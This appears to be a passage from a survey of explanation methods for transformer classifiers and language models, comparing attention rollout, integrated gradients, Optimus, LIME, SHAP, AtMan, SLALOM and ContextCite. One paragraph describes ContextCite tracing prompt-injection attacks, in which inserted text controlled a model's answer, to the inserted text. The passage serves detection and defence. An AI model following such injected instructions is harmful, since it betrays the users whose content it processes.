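Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign sets negative results to zero. The gradient makes the explanation depend on the class. In a photograph of two animals, the method can highlight the animal that matches the chosen class, while rollout highlights the same areas for both classes.

The LRP step also needed a correction, because relevance can become very large at a residual connection. If the two branches contribute 100 and −99 to a sum of 1, LRP splits a relevance of 1 into 100 and −99. Chefer and colleagues rescale these to 0.503 and 0.497, which still total 1, but the rescaling hides that the second branch opposed the first.

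They tested the method on ViT-base, a vision transformer, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They masked pixels in order of relevance, either most relevant first or least relevant first, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. On a smaller set of images, they measured how well the highlighted area matched the object's outline.

| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Pixels correct in outline |
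|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in the last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 | 67.84% |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 73.54% |
| LRP | 41.94 | 43.49 | 51.09% |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.03 | 54.16 | 79.70% |
| The same, last layer only | 18.01 | 52.43 | 78.32% |

The method did best on all three measures, although it beat rollout by only about one point when the least relevant pixels were removed first. Most of the improvement over plain attention comes from the gradients and relevance, since the last layer alone does nearly as well as all the layers combined. On film reviews classified by BERT, the method's top 10 to 80 tokens also matched the words marked by human annotators more closely than the other methods' top tokens did, but this only tests plausibility.

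The method's main defect is that it discards negative evidence. In a negative review, "charming" can get a score near zero, but never one that marks it as evidence for the positive class. The scores also can't show how much each token contributed to a logit, though they can rank the tokens. The LRP step conserves relevance, but the method then multiplies by gradients, drops the negative products and adds the identity matrix, which breaks that conservation.

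*Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula but ignores most heads. It keeps heads that usually attend to a fixed relative position, such as the previous word, and heads that follow one of four grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its subject. The paper reports improvements over earlier methods of more than 3.56% on classification and 33.02% on question answering. But choosing heads by their grammatical role assumes that the model's decision depends on them, and the explanation would be misleading if the model relied on some other kind of head.

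### Layer-wise integrated gradients

Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, keep the negative scores. Their method, context-aware layer-wise integrated gradients (CA-LIG), first applies integrated gradients to the vectors that enter each layer:

$$R^{(\ell)} = \left(x^{(\ell)} - x'^{(\ell)}\right) \odot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x^{(\ell)}(\alpha_k)}$$

Here $x^{(\ell)}$ contains the actual token vectors at layer $\ell$, $x'^{(\ell)}$ is a neutral baseline, and $y_c$ is the score for the class. The method computes gradients at $m$ points on the line between the baseline and the actual vectors. Summing over each vector's coordinates gives each token a signed score at every layer. The method then rescales these scores, multiplies them by the gradients of the attention weights, averages over heads and adds the identity matrix. Finally, it multiplies the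 resulting matrices across layers, as rollout does.

On images, they restored the most relevant patches to a blurred picture and, separately, deleted them from the original. The area under the insertion curve, where higher is better, was 0.617 for CA-LIG, 0.567 for the method of Chefer and colleagues, and 0.473 for ordinary integrated gradients. The areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better, were 0.215, 0.237 and 0.346, respectively. On text, they again compared the methods numerically with words marked by people, and CA-LIG matched these words better than the other methods did. The evidence for its faithfulness therefore comes mostly from images.

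They also traced one sentence, "This movie was absolutely amazing", through a 12-layer BERT. The relevance scores rose sharply at layers 8 and 12, while the average attention to the classification marker hardly changed. In this example, at least, attention weights alone would not have shown in which layers the model formed its prediction.

Integrated gradients at any one layer add up to the difference between the real output and the baseline output. The product across layers doesn't preserve this sum, and Mersha and Kalita claim only that it is approximately preserved. Multiplying signed scores can also turn evidence against a class into evidence for it. For example, if a path from a token to the output has scores of −0.3 and −0.4 in successive layers, the product is +0.12. The method also needs a lot of computation, since one explanation takes about 600 forward and backward passes with 12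 layers and the 50 steps that Mersha and Kalita use. They have not tried it on models that generate text.

### Optimus: choosing among attention maps

Mylonas and Mollas, who work in the group that developed LioNets, took a different approach to attention in Optimus, a method they developed with Tsoumakas. They could not find one way of combining attention weights that worked best everywhere, so they let the choice vary. Optimus can average the matrices from different heads, multiply them or pick a single head, and it has the same options for layers. It then reads token scores from the resulting matrix in one of four ways, such as using the attention that the classification marker gives to each token, or the attention that each token gives to the marker. A BERT with 12 layers of 12 heads therefore has 14 × 14 × 4 = 784 possible explanations.

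Optimus Prime evaluates every combination for each input and keeps the best. Optimus Batch finds the combination that does best on an initial set of texts and uses it for every later text. Optimus Label makes a separate choice for each label when a text can have several.

To decide which explanation is best, Mylonas and colleagues designed a measure called ranked faithful truthfulness (RFT). It replaces each token in turn with the symbol for an unknown word and records the change in the predicted probability. Replacement disturbs the rest of the text less than deletion, which would shift the later tokens. For $n$ tokens,

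$$\text{RFT} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{v_i}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the token's rank by the size of its score. If the score is positive, $v_i$ is the drop in probability when the token is replaced. If it is negative, $v_i$ is the rise, and if it is zero, $v_i$ is minus the size of the change. Suppose replacing three tokens lowers the probability by 0.30 and 0.06 and raises it by 0.03. Positive scores that rank them in this order give an RFT of (0.30 + 0.03 − 0.01) / 3 = 0.107. Swapping the first two ranks reduces it to 0.067.

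Mylonas and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and DistilBERT on seven datasets. Two contain hate speech (HateXplain and Ethos), two are medical (notes on stroke scans and abstracts on cancer), two cover sentiment and style (film reviews and Hummingbird), and e-SNLI is for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives RFT for BERT. For the five datasets with human annotations, the figure in brackets measures how well the scores rank the reasons annotators marked (words or sentences) above the rest of the text.

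| Dataset | LIME | Integrated gradients | Averaged attention | Optimus Batch | Optimus Prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.180 (0.296) | 0.487 (0.391) | 0.455 (0.366) | 0.465 (0.374) | 0.528 (0.369) |
| Ethos | 0.483 | 0.515 | 0.422 | 0.444 | 0.543 |
| Stroke notes | 0.068 | 0.079 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.110 |
| Cancer abstracts (sentences) | 0.141 (0.367) | 0.270 (0.646) | 0.244 (0.554) | 0.273 (0.557) | 0.360 (0.511) |
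| Film reviews | 0.011 (0.139) | 0.062 (0.169) | 0.132 (0.176) | 0.137 (0.183) | 0.242 (0.188) |
| Hummingbird | 0.356 (0.506) | 0.151 (0.366) | 0.226 (0.399) | 0.269 (0.483) | 0.408 (0.479) |
| e-SNLI | 0.292 (0.477) | 0.277 (0.446) | 0.246 (0.411) | 0.453 (0.510) | 0.636 (0.500) |

Optimus Prime has the highest RFT on every dataset in the table, but it also uses RFT to select its explanations from 784 candidates. Averaged attention is one of those candidates, so Optimus Prime can never have a lower RFT than it does. LIME and integrated gradients each had only one candidate. Measured against human annotations, Optimus Prime comes first only on the film reviews.

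Mylonas and colleagues defend RFT by showing that it tends to agree with the annotations. Across the explanation methods, including every attention combination, the correlation between RFT and the human-based score averaged 0.73 for BERT and 0.84 for DistilBERT, compared with 0.66 and 0.79 for a simpler measure that replaces only the top token. On the film reviews, the correlation for BERT was only 0.51. Moreover, agreement with annotators is a sign of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

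Another difficulty is that computing RFT already requires measuring the effect of replacing every token. Those effects, used directly as scores, would get the highest possible RFT, which is 0.113 in the example with three tokens. Optimus Prime therefore measures these effects and then searches for the attention map that best matches them. You and colleagues found that such effects can rank tokens poorly in long reviews. Optimus Batch largely avoids the difficulty because it needs no replacements after its initial search. It had a higher RFT than integrated gradients on five of the seven datasets in the table, and it agreed better with the annotators on three of five.

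Running times differ accordingly. On the short texts of HateXplain, LIME took 38 seconds per explanation, Optimus Prime took 3 seconds, integrated gradients took 0.4 seconds, and Optimus Batch took almost no time. On film reviews, Optimus Prime took 132 seconds.

Mylonas and colleagues also tried to obtain negative scores by using the raw attention scores, without the softmax. With simple averaging, many explanations then had only negative scores, and this version had the worst average rank on RFT. The sign of a raw score has no fixed meaning, because adding the same number to all of a position's scores leaves its attention weights unchanged.

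Katsaki, Aivazidis and colleagues extended Optimus to RoBERTa and ALBERT and to three-class tasks in *On the Adaptability of Attention-Based Interpretability in Different Transformer Architectures*. Their new version, Optimus Class, chooses a combination for each class of each text. They compared it with Optimus Batch on four models and two datasets. In all eight cases, Optimus Class had the higher RFT, but Optimus Batch agreed better with the human annotations. For BERT on e-SNLI, RFT was 0.876 for Optimus Class and 0.615 for Optimus Batch, while the scores against human annotations were 0.443 and 0.614. Choosing separately for each text therefore raised RFT, which was used to make the choice, but reduced agreement with the independent human annotations.

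The time for one e-SNLI explanation also fell from 3.35 to 2.70 seconds. GPT-2 was left out because it doesn't classify a text from a marker at the start or from an average over all tokens, so Optimus remains untested on models that generate text.

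## Can a simple local model imitate a transformer?

Optimus chooses which attention map to keep by replacing tokens and measuring how the prediction changes. LIME and methods based on Shapley values build the whole explanation from such changes, so they need no special rules for softmax or LayerNorm. But they assume that a simple model can imitate the transformer on altered versions of a text.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) describes how LIME samples. For a text with $d$ distinct words, LIME picks a number from 1 to $d$, each equally likely, and then picks that many of the words at random. It replaces every occurrence of these words with a symbol for an unknown word.

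A token's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that token is added, taken over every order in which the tokens can be added to an empty text. A text of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ subsets, so exact values are infeasible to compute for most texts. KernelSHAP estimates them by fitting a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs on a sample of subsets. Like LIME, it represents the output as a constant plus one number for each token present.

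### What it means for a token to be absent

Both methods need a rule for what the network receives in place of an absent token. Sarpong and Commey call this rule the value function and describe three standard versions. One uses a fixed reference value, another draws a random replacement from a reference distribution, and the third draws a replacement that fits the features still present. If "York" is missing after "New", a replacement that fits will often be "York" again, so the word seems to matter little. A replacement drawn without regard to "New" makes "York" seem to matter more.

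These versions assume a fixed number of inputs. A transformer accepts texts of different lengths, so one can also delete the token or keep it in place and hide it from attention. The head with a fixed query of 1 and the tokens 2 and 1 gives a different result for each choice. Its output is 1.731. In every row except the last, a token's score is how much the output falls when only that token is absent.

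| Meaning of "absent" | Output without the smaller token | Score of the larger token | Score of the smaller token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value removed, attention weights fixed | 1.462 | 1.462 | 0.269 |
| Token deleted | 2.000 | 0.731 | −0.269 |
| Token set to zero | 1.762 | 1.000 | −0.031 |
| Token replaced by a mask worth 0.5 | 1.726 | 0.920 | 0.005 |
| Attention score multiplied by 0.1 | 1.870 | 0.421 | −0.139 |
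| Shapley value, with deletion | – | 1.366 | 0.366 |

When the attention weights are held fixed, the score measures how much of the output came through the token's value. Deleting the token shows what the head would produce from the other token alone. A token set to zero still receives 12% of the attention, so zeroing the smaller token measures its effect relative to an uninformative token rather than to no token. A mask symbol has its own key and value, and both affect the score. If the mask is set to 0.5, the smaller token seems to have almost no effect.

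The Shapley value averages a token's effect in two situations. The smaller token raises the output from 0 to 1 when added to an empty text, and lowers it from 2 to 1.731 when added after the larger token. The 0 is a convention, because a softmax over no tokens is undefined. If the empty output were 1.5, the Shapley values would be 0.616 for the larger token and −0.384 for the smaller one, so the smaller token would appear to lower the output. A real classifier usually keeps its special markers when all the words are removed, so it does produce an output for an empty text, but that output can affect the scores just as much.

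None of these numbers is wrong. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that studies should report theirs.

### Hiding a token from attention

The row that multiplies the attention score follows AtMan, a method that Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) designed for models that generate text. AtMan multiplies a token's attention scores by 0.1 in every head and layer, before the softmax. It then measures how much the cross-entropy of the target text rises, which shows how far the probability the model assigns to that text has fallen. For the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and", the continuation "fries" had a cross-entropy of 1.72, and suppressing "burgers" gave the highest score of any token, 14.2.

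Multiplying a token's attention scores by 0.1 leaves the text intact and introduces no foreign symbol. Deiseroth and colleagues report that hiding tokens completely worked less well. But the multiplication reduces attention only if the score is positive. A score of −2 becomes −0.2, which raises its exponential from 0.135 to 0.819 and gives the token more attention. The method also can't fully suppress the last token of a prompt, because the model predicts from the residual stream at that position, which begins with that token's own embedding.

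On SQuAD questions answered by the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, AtMan's scores identified the answer in the text with a mean average precision of 73.7%, compared with 72.7% for the method of Chefer and colleagues and 49.5% for integrated gradients. AtMan also uses little memory, which helps with models that nearly fill a processor's memory. Deiseroth and colleagues also tried LIME and SHAP, but these needed too many passes through the model to be practical.

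### Why an average is hard to imitate with a sum

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) argues that additive surrogates do not suit transformers. The two-token head shows the difficulty. With deletion and an empty output of 0, its four possible outputs are 0, 1, 2 and 1.731. The best additive fit misses each of them by 0.317, because adding the smaller token raises the output from 0 to 1 when the input is empty but lowers it from 2 to 1.731 when the larger token is present.

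Their proof uses a text that repeats one word $k$ times. All copies have the same key and value $v$, so each gets $1/k$ of the attention, and the head's output is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{k}\, v = v$$

The residual stream also starts with the same embedding at every position, so the classifier gives the same output for one copy of a word as for ten. For $k$ copies, an additive model would give $b + kw$, where $b$ is a constant and $w$ is the word's weight. The two agree for every $k$ only if $w$ is zero. Adding more heads doesn't change this, because the same argument applies to each head. It also applies to deeper networks, because the vectors at all positions stay identical from layer to layer. The result also covers additive models whose weights depend on a word's position, except those that are constant or depend only on the first token.

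Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that the proof leaves out position vectors, but argue that a feedforward layer of realistic size could not undo the softmax for so many possible sequences. That seems too pessimistic. If a head attends equally to all tokens, its output is an average, and the feedforward layer only needs to multiply this by the text's length to get a sum. Position vectors can supply the length. A classification marker, which the proof also leaves out, can supply it too, because the marker's share of the attention shrinks as the text grows.

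The experiments by Leemann and colleagues are important because they used ordinary transformers with position vectors. They generated texts averaging 15 words from a vocabulary of ten words, each with a fixed weight in the log odds, and tested the trained models on repetitions of "perfect", which had a weight of 1.5. As the number of repetitions increased, the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, however many layers the models had, while two-layer ReLU networks roughly followed the sum of the weights. A transformer may be able to add the weights, but these did not learn to do so in a way that extended to repeated words.

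SHAP scores for the transformers were above the true weight of 1.5 on short repetitions and below it on long ones. The scores can still describe the transformers well. If the output barely changes with length, equal copies have to share a nearly constant total, so each copy's share falls as the text grows. The transformers had not learned the rule behind the data, so no faithful explanation of them could have recovered it.

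The proof also concerns a sum that must work for every text, whereas a surrogate only has to fit altered versions of one text. When only a small part of a long text changes, an average behaves almost like a sum. Suppose a head attends equally to 100 tokens, and two of them have values 3 above the average. Deleting either one lowers the output by 0.0303, and deleting both lowers it by 0.0612, which is very close to twice as much.

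### Two numbers per token

Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate called SLALOM, which gives each token a value $v$ and an importance $s$:

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i \, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

A token's value is the output for that token alone, and its importance determines how much it counts when other tokens are present. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but a very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it.

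The head with two tokens is itself a SLALOM, and three runs are enough to recover it. Running the head on each token alone gives the values, 2 and 1. Running it on the full text gives 1.731, which lies 73.1% of the way from 1 to 2, so the token with value 2 has a weight of 0.731. The importances therefore differ by $\ln(0.731/0.269) = 1$. Only this difference affects the output, as with raw attention scores.

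This exact procedure is numerically unstable, so Leemann and colleagues instead fit the surrogate to many runs of the transformer. A faster version uses random two-token texts, and a more accurate one uses copies of the explained text with a few tokens removed. To test the explanations, they removed up to ten tokens from each text and used the explanations to predict the change in output. The more accurate version had up to 70% less squared error than the next-best method, AttnLRP read as a linear model. Part of this advantage may come from fitting SLALOM to the same kind of altered text as the test used, and from giving each token two numbers instead of one.

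The advantage mostly disappears when the task is only to rank tokens. The table shows the area from a perturbation test of the rankings on IMDB reviews (lower is better) and the average time per explanation. SLALOM's values and importances had to be combined into one score for this test.

| Method | BERT | DistilBERT | GPT-2 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLALOM, accurate version | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.050 | 3.77 |
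| LIME | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.230 | 3.93 |
| SHAP | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.042 | 11.56 |
| AttnLRP | 0.030 | 0.023 | 0.069 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.557 | 0.495 | 0.454 | 0.02 |

The combined score, $v \cdot e^{s}$, is not proportional to the effect of slightly reducing a token's presence, although Leemann and colleagues present it that way. Their derivation gives that effect as $\alpha_i (v_i - F)$. For the smaller token in the example, the effect is −0.197, while the combined score is positive. The combined scores rank tokens by attention weight times value, as the constant-weight rule would for a single head.

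SLALOM is also limited because its output is a weighted average of the tokens' separate values, so it can never lie outside their range. If "slow" and "dull" each give an output of −1 alone, "slow, dull" must also give −1, though a classifier might well give a more negative output for the two together. Leemann and colleagues note that the method does not cover the meaning of phrases.

### Attention, gradients and LIME on the same model

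Lopardo and colleagues derived formulas for several explanations of one small classifier. It has a single attention layer and a linear output, with no residual connections and no feedforward layer. For one head, let $a_t$ be the attention weight on token $t$, $s_t$ its attention score, $u_t$ the output that its value alone would produce, and $o$ the head's contribution to the output. Gradient × input then gives the token

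$$a_t \left( u_t + s_t \, (u_t - o) \right)$$

The first term is the token's share under fixed weights, and the rest is the effect through the key. LIME's score is approximately proportional to

$$a_t u_t - \tilde{a}_t \tilde{u}_t$$

where $\tilde{a}_t$ and $\tilde{u}_t$ are the corresponding quantities for the unknown-word symbol, with its attention weight taken from a text made entirely of such symbols. Gradient × input and LIME both include $u_t$, which attention weights leave out, and Lopardo and colleagues conclude that they give more insight for this reason.

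The formula for LIME also shows that its scores depend on the replacement symbol. If a neutral word contributes nothing and the unknown-word symbol that replaces it contributes −0.02, LIME gives the word a positive score, as if it supported the class. Lopardo and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the replacement's embedding carefully.

The formula matched LIME's actual output closely on a review of 99 tokens, even though the model contains a softmax. One reason is that the theorem assumes the text is much shorter than the model's maximum length and the unused positions are filled with padding that also receives attention. Replacing a few words then hardly changes the softmax's denominator, so the head acts almost like a sum. In practice, transformers usually mask the padding, so the remaining words share all the attention. The theorem therefore covers a case where the objection of Leemann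 and colleagues barely applies.

### Sentences instead of words

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, found that an additive surrogate often worked well when its units were whole sentences. Their method explains answers that a language model bases on a supplied context, such as a news article. It deletes a random selection of sentences, with every selection equally likely, and computes the probability that the model would still write the same answer. After many such deletions, it uses lasso to fit

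$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

where $p$ is the probability of the answer, $z_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it is not, and $w_i$ is the sentence's score.

In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 scores from 32 measurements, but lasso favours scores of zero and can find a good solution if only a few sentences matter. Removing the two most important sentences together had nearly the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the answer's probability by at least a factor of two, and they found that few sentences were relevant in other texts too.

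ContextCite tested its method with 32, 64, 128 and 256 deletions on summaries and on answers to questions. It measured how far the answer's probability fell after removing the top-ranked sentences, and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random deletions. Even with 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat average attention, gradient norms, semantic similarity and leave-one-out on both measures. It also did best in a smaller test on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Average attention came close on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Both measures involve removing sentences, which is also how ContextCite collects its data. The comparison did not include AttnLRP or the constant-weight rule.

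The surrogate predicted the effects of deletions less accurately when the units were single words instead of sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that an answer depends on more words than sentences, and that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do. For example, a model needs all three words of "scoreless third quarter" together to answer a question about it. Deleting the whole sentence removes all three at once, so the surrogate doesn't have to represent their interaction.

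Random deletion may also help. If each of 98 sentences has an even chance of staying, 39 to 59 usually remain, so the amount of competing text stays fairly stable. LIME, by contrast, is as likely to remove ten words from a text as 90.

Sentences can still interact. Suppose a context states the same fact in two sentences, and the log odds of the answer are 10 if at least one is present and 0 if neither is. Leave-one-out gives each sentence a score of 0. The additive fit gives each a more useful score of 5, but its predictions are off by 2.5 in all four combinations of present and absent sentences. Questions that need facts from two sentences cause the opposite problem, because neither sentence helps without the other.

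### Explaining a generated passage

AtMan combines the predictions for a passage's tokens by averaging their cross-entropy, while ContextCite uses the probability of the whole passage, which is the product of the tokens' probabilities. For 50 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, this product is 0.005. If deleting a sentence lowers each probability to 0.8, the product falls to 0.000014. The drop is only about 0.005 in probability but 5.9 in log odds, so a surrogate fitted to raw probabilities would do badly here. Scores also tend to grow with the length of the passage, so a score of 6 means something different for a long sentence than for a single word.

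ContextCite can also explain one statement from a longer answer. It computes the probability of that statement given the remaining context, the question and the part of the answer already written. The earlier sentences stay fixed, so if one of them already contains a name from the article, the model can copy the name from that sentence, and the article may get a low score for the later mention. The question also stays fixed and gets no score.

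Low scores for every sentence can be informative. When Llama 3 answered that the politician Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party of Australia, no sentence in the supplied article scored above 0.04. The model may have learned the answer in training, or so many sentences may have implied it that enough were always left when others were removed.

ContextCite measures the probability of the exact words rather than of their meaning. If deleting a sentence makes the model more likely to write "was detained" than the original "was arrested", that sentence's score rises even though the claim is the same. A high score means that a sentence helped cause the statement, but the sentence may not support it. For example, if the model misreads a sentence and produces a false statement, ContextCite should point to the sentence it misread.

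This makes ContextCite useful for finding hidden instructions in a context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on successful attacks, in which someone had inserted text to control the model's answer. The inserted text got the highest score in 90 of 91 cases for one automated attack on Llama 3. On Phi-3-mini, it got the highest score in 90% of cases for handwritten attacks and 85% for another automated attack, with only about 20 cases each. In one of the misses, Phi-3-mini had refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and the highest score went to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused without the inserted text, so ContextCite had probably found the real cause of the refusal.

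## Which transformer activations could serve as the latent space?

ContextCite and LIME alter the text. LioNets alters one internal vector that represents the whole input, but a transformer produces a vector for every position after every block. A suitable latent space has to contain all the information about the text that reaches the output, because otherwise the output can still depend on information that the change didn't affect. It should also be small enough to explore. The table compares the candidates for a 128-token text in BERT-base, whose vectors have 768 coordinates.

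| Activations | Numbers | Do they carry everything that reaches the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Summary vector after the last block | 768 | Yes |
| Summary vector at a lower layer | 768 | No, because later blocks also read the other positions |
| Average over positions after the last block | 768 | Only if the classifier itself uses the average |
| All positions at one layer | 98,304 | Yes |
| Feedforward activations in one block | 393,216 | No, because the residual stream bypasses them |

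### A single vector

After the last block, a BERT-type classifier uses only the vector at the marker's position. This is the closest match to the vector that LioNets uses. But the output layer computes the logit of class $c$ as a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates $h_k$:

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck} h_k$$

The products $w_{ck} h_k$ already split the logit exactly among the coordinates, so a surrogate fitted to the coordinates would add nothing. What needs explaining is how the words produced those coordinates, and that happens in the blocks below. (Many BERT classifiers insert one more small layer with a tanh function, in which case the formula applies to that layer's output.)

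With two classes, the decision depends on just one direction in the 768-dimensional space, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. Noise that is equally strong in all directions has on average 1/768 of its squared length along that direction, or about 3.6% of its length. Most random changes to the summary vector therefore hardly affect the decision.

Below the last block, the summary vector is no longer enough on its own, because the marker's attention heads still have to attend to the other 127 positions. Changing the marker's vector doesn't affect those positions, so the last block can restore some of the information that the change removed.

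A next-token model has no summary marker, so the natural candidate is the vector at the last position. It has 4,096 coordinates in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. After the last block, this vector fully determines the prediction of the next token, but not of the tokens after it. Those also depend on the keys and values stored at earlier positions. If a prompt has 100 tokens and the model has 32 blocks, altering the last position's vector after block 16 changes the keys and values at that position in the remaining 16 blocks, which are 0.5% of all the keys and values stored for the prompt.

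Changing the activation at a single position can redirect an answer. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and moved its activation at only the first position of the response towards those that accompany refusals. The model refused to answer. The change was stronger than researchers normally apply when they alter every position. The model also generates each word based on the ones before it, so the opening of the refusal may have caused part of the effect.

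An average over positions has the same number of dimensions whatever the length of the text. If the classifier averages the final vectors, this average has the same advantages and problem as the summary vector. Other models never compute the average, so there is no single way to put an altered one back into the network. In a text with 128 positions, adding the change to every position gives the same new average as adding 128 times the change to one position, but the network may respond very differently.

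### All the vectors together

At any layer, the vectors at all positions together carry everything that reaches the output. But they contain exactly as many numbers as the embedded text, so using them all loses the reduction in dimension that Mollas and colleagues counted as an advantage. LioNets makes three neighbours for each coordinate, which would mean 2,304 neighbours for one BERT-base vector and 294,912 for 128 vectors. The number of coordinates also changes with the length of the text, from 15,360 for 20 tokens to 98,304 for 128, so measuring the distance between two texts of different lengths requires a rule for matching their positions.

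*Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2022) reviews research on the activations inside the feedforward layers and notes that these layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters. These activations are a poor choice for LioNets because each vector is four times as wide as the residual stream. Changing them in one block also does not change what is already in the residual stream.

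### Choosing a layer

*Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* (Hou and Castanon, 2023) explains that after the first block, every position's vector depends on the whole input. A score for a position therefore can't be read directly as a score for the word there.

Hou and Castanon translate such scores back to words. They compute gradient × activation at a chosen layer, which gives each position a score. They then apply the output layer that predicted hidden words during pre-training, and use its probabilities to divide each position's score among the words of the text. If a position has a score of 0.5 and the probabilities are 0.7 for "dull" and 0.1 for "plot", the two words receive 0.35 and 0.05. They discard the rest, which belongs to words outside the text.

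They tested the method on RoBERTa-base, which has 12 layers, using film reviews from SST-2 and news articles from AG News. In one test they restored the highest-scoring tokens of a hidden text first, and in the other they hid the lowest-scoring tokens first. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve. They report that higher scores are better for restoration and lower scores are better for hiding.

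| Layer | SST-2, restoring | SST-2, hiding | AG News, restoring | AG News, hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.853 | 0.804 |
| 5 | 0.832 | 0.640 | – | – |
| 6 | 0.854 | 0.617 | 0.895 | 0.739 |
| 7 | 0.867 | 0.609 | – | – |
| 8 | 0.836 | 0.660 | 0.867 | 0.782 |
| 9 | – | – | 0.879 | 0.774 |
| Random order | 0.748 | 0.770 | 0.829 | 0.841 |

A low hiding score indicates success only if the most important tokens are hidden first. Hou and Castanon interpret low scores as success, although they describe hiding tokens in the opposite order.

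The middle layers did clearly better than the embeddings, though the table somewhat overstates the method's performance because it covers only the best layers for each dataset. On AG News, layer 6 came close to Shapley values when restoring tokens (0.895 against 0.905) but was far behind when hiding them (0.739 against 0.567). The highest-scoring words from the best layers also overlapped less between classes than those of competing methods, which Hou and Castanon take as a sign that these layers hold less information about word order and grammar. The results also depend on the translation step, because the pre-trained output layer was trained to decode only the final layer and may decode some lower layers better than others.

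In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) favour the early layers instead. They used a 12-layer BERT trained to classify IMDB reviews. In each of 500 reviews, they replaced single tokens with the nearest other token in the embedding table, kept the five replacements that moved the embedded text least, and tracked how the activations changed through the network. The average distance between the original and altered activations grew with depth, except at the last layer, and so did its variance. Conti and colleagues conclude that early layers are more robust and can stand in for the input in explanations.

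LioNets, however, aims to find inputs that the network treats as similar. A small shift in an early layer is not an advantage for this purpose, because distances there are still close to distances between embeddings. Raw distances are also hard to compare across layers, because the typical distance between two texts may vary by layer.

Another of their observations is more useful for choosing a layer. They looked up the token whose embedding was closest to the vector at the position of "ashamed" in one review. It was still "ashamed" after layer 9, but after layer 10 it was the end-of-text marker, and after layer 12 the nearest tokens included "2005" and "courses". The vectors in layers 5 to 9, which did best for Hou and Castanon, might therefore carry information about the decision while still resembling their words. This inference relies on a single word and combines results from two different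 models.

A single layer can also contain information that the next layer removes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's contributions, most strongly for tokens that depend on context. Text decoded from layer 7 could therefore reflect something that is gone after layer 8.

### Moving within the space

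LioNets adds noise to each coordinate independently and keeps each coordinate within its range in the training data. The resulting vector stays inside a box, but real activations may fill only part of it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes always contains the vectors made by swapping single coordinates between its members. If the real vectors fill a circle of radius 1, for example, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. A circle fills 79% of the square around it, but a ten-dimensional ball fills only 0.25% of its box.

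Matching the correlations between coordinates makes synthetic activations more realistic, but they can still be distinguished from real ones. Finlayson and colleagues generated synthetic activations with the same means and covariances as real ones and measured how much the length of each grew over a few layers. Real activations usually grew moderately, while synthetic ones often shrank. At the best layer of each model, ranking by this growth placed a real activation above a synthetic one 96.5% of the time in Qwen 3 8B, 98.3% in Llama and 99.7% in OLMo 3 7B. These activations were wholly synthetic, so a small change to a real activation may be much harder to detect.

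Small changes may instead have too little effect on the model's predictions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations in an early layer of six language models and found that small rotations barely affected the later layers. In Gemma-2-9B, rotations of 20 to 30 degrees along chosen directions changed the subject of the generated text. By comparison, LioNets' normal noise on one coordinate rotates a 768-dimensional vector by about 2 degrees if the coordinates have a mean of zero and equal spread. A decoder with perfect round-trip consistency would then produce neighbours with almost identical predictions, leaving the surrogate little to learn from.

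Interpolation between two real texts allows larger steps. Finlayson and colleagues moved along an arc between pairs of real activations and measured how quickly the output of the next few layers changed. It changed slowly near each activation and quickly somewhere in between. Pairs of synthetic activations usually lacked this region of rapid change. Evenly spaced points on an arc between real activations would therefore tend to behave like one text or the other, and a linear surrogate would have to fit something close to a step function.

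A curved path may avoid some of this. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested this with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving along a curve fitted to the activations gave outputs closer to the model's natural ones than moving in a straight line did. However, most differences between two reviews have no known order like that of weekdays.

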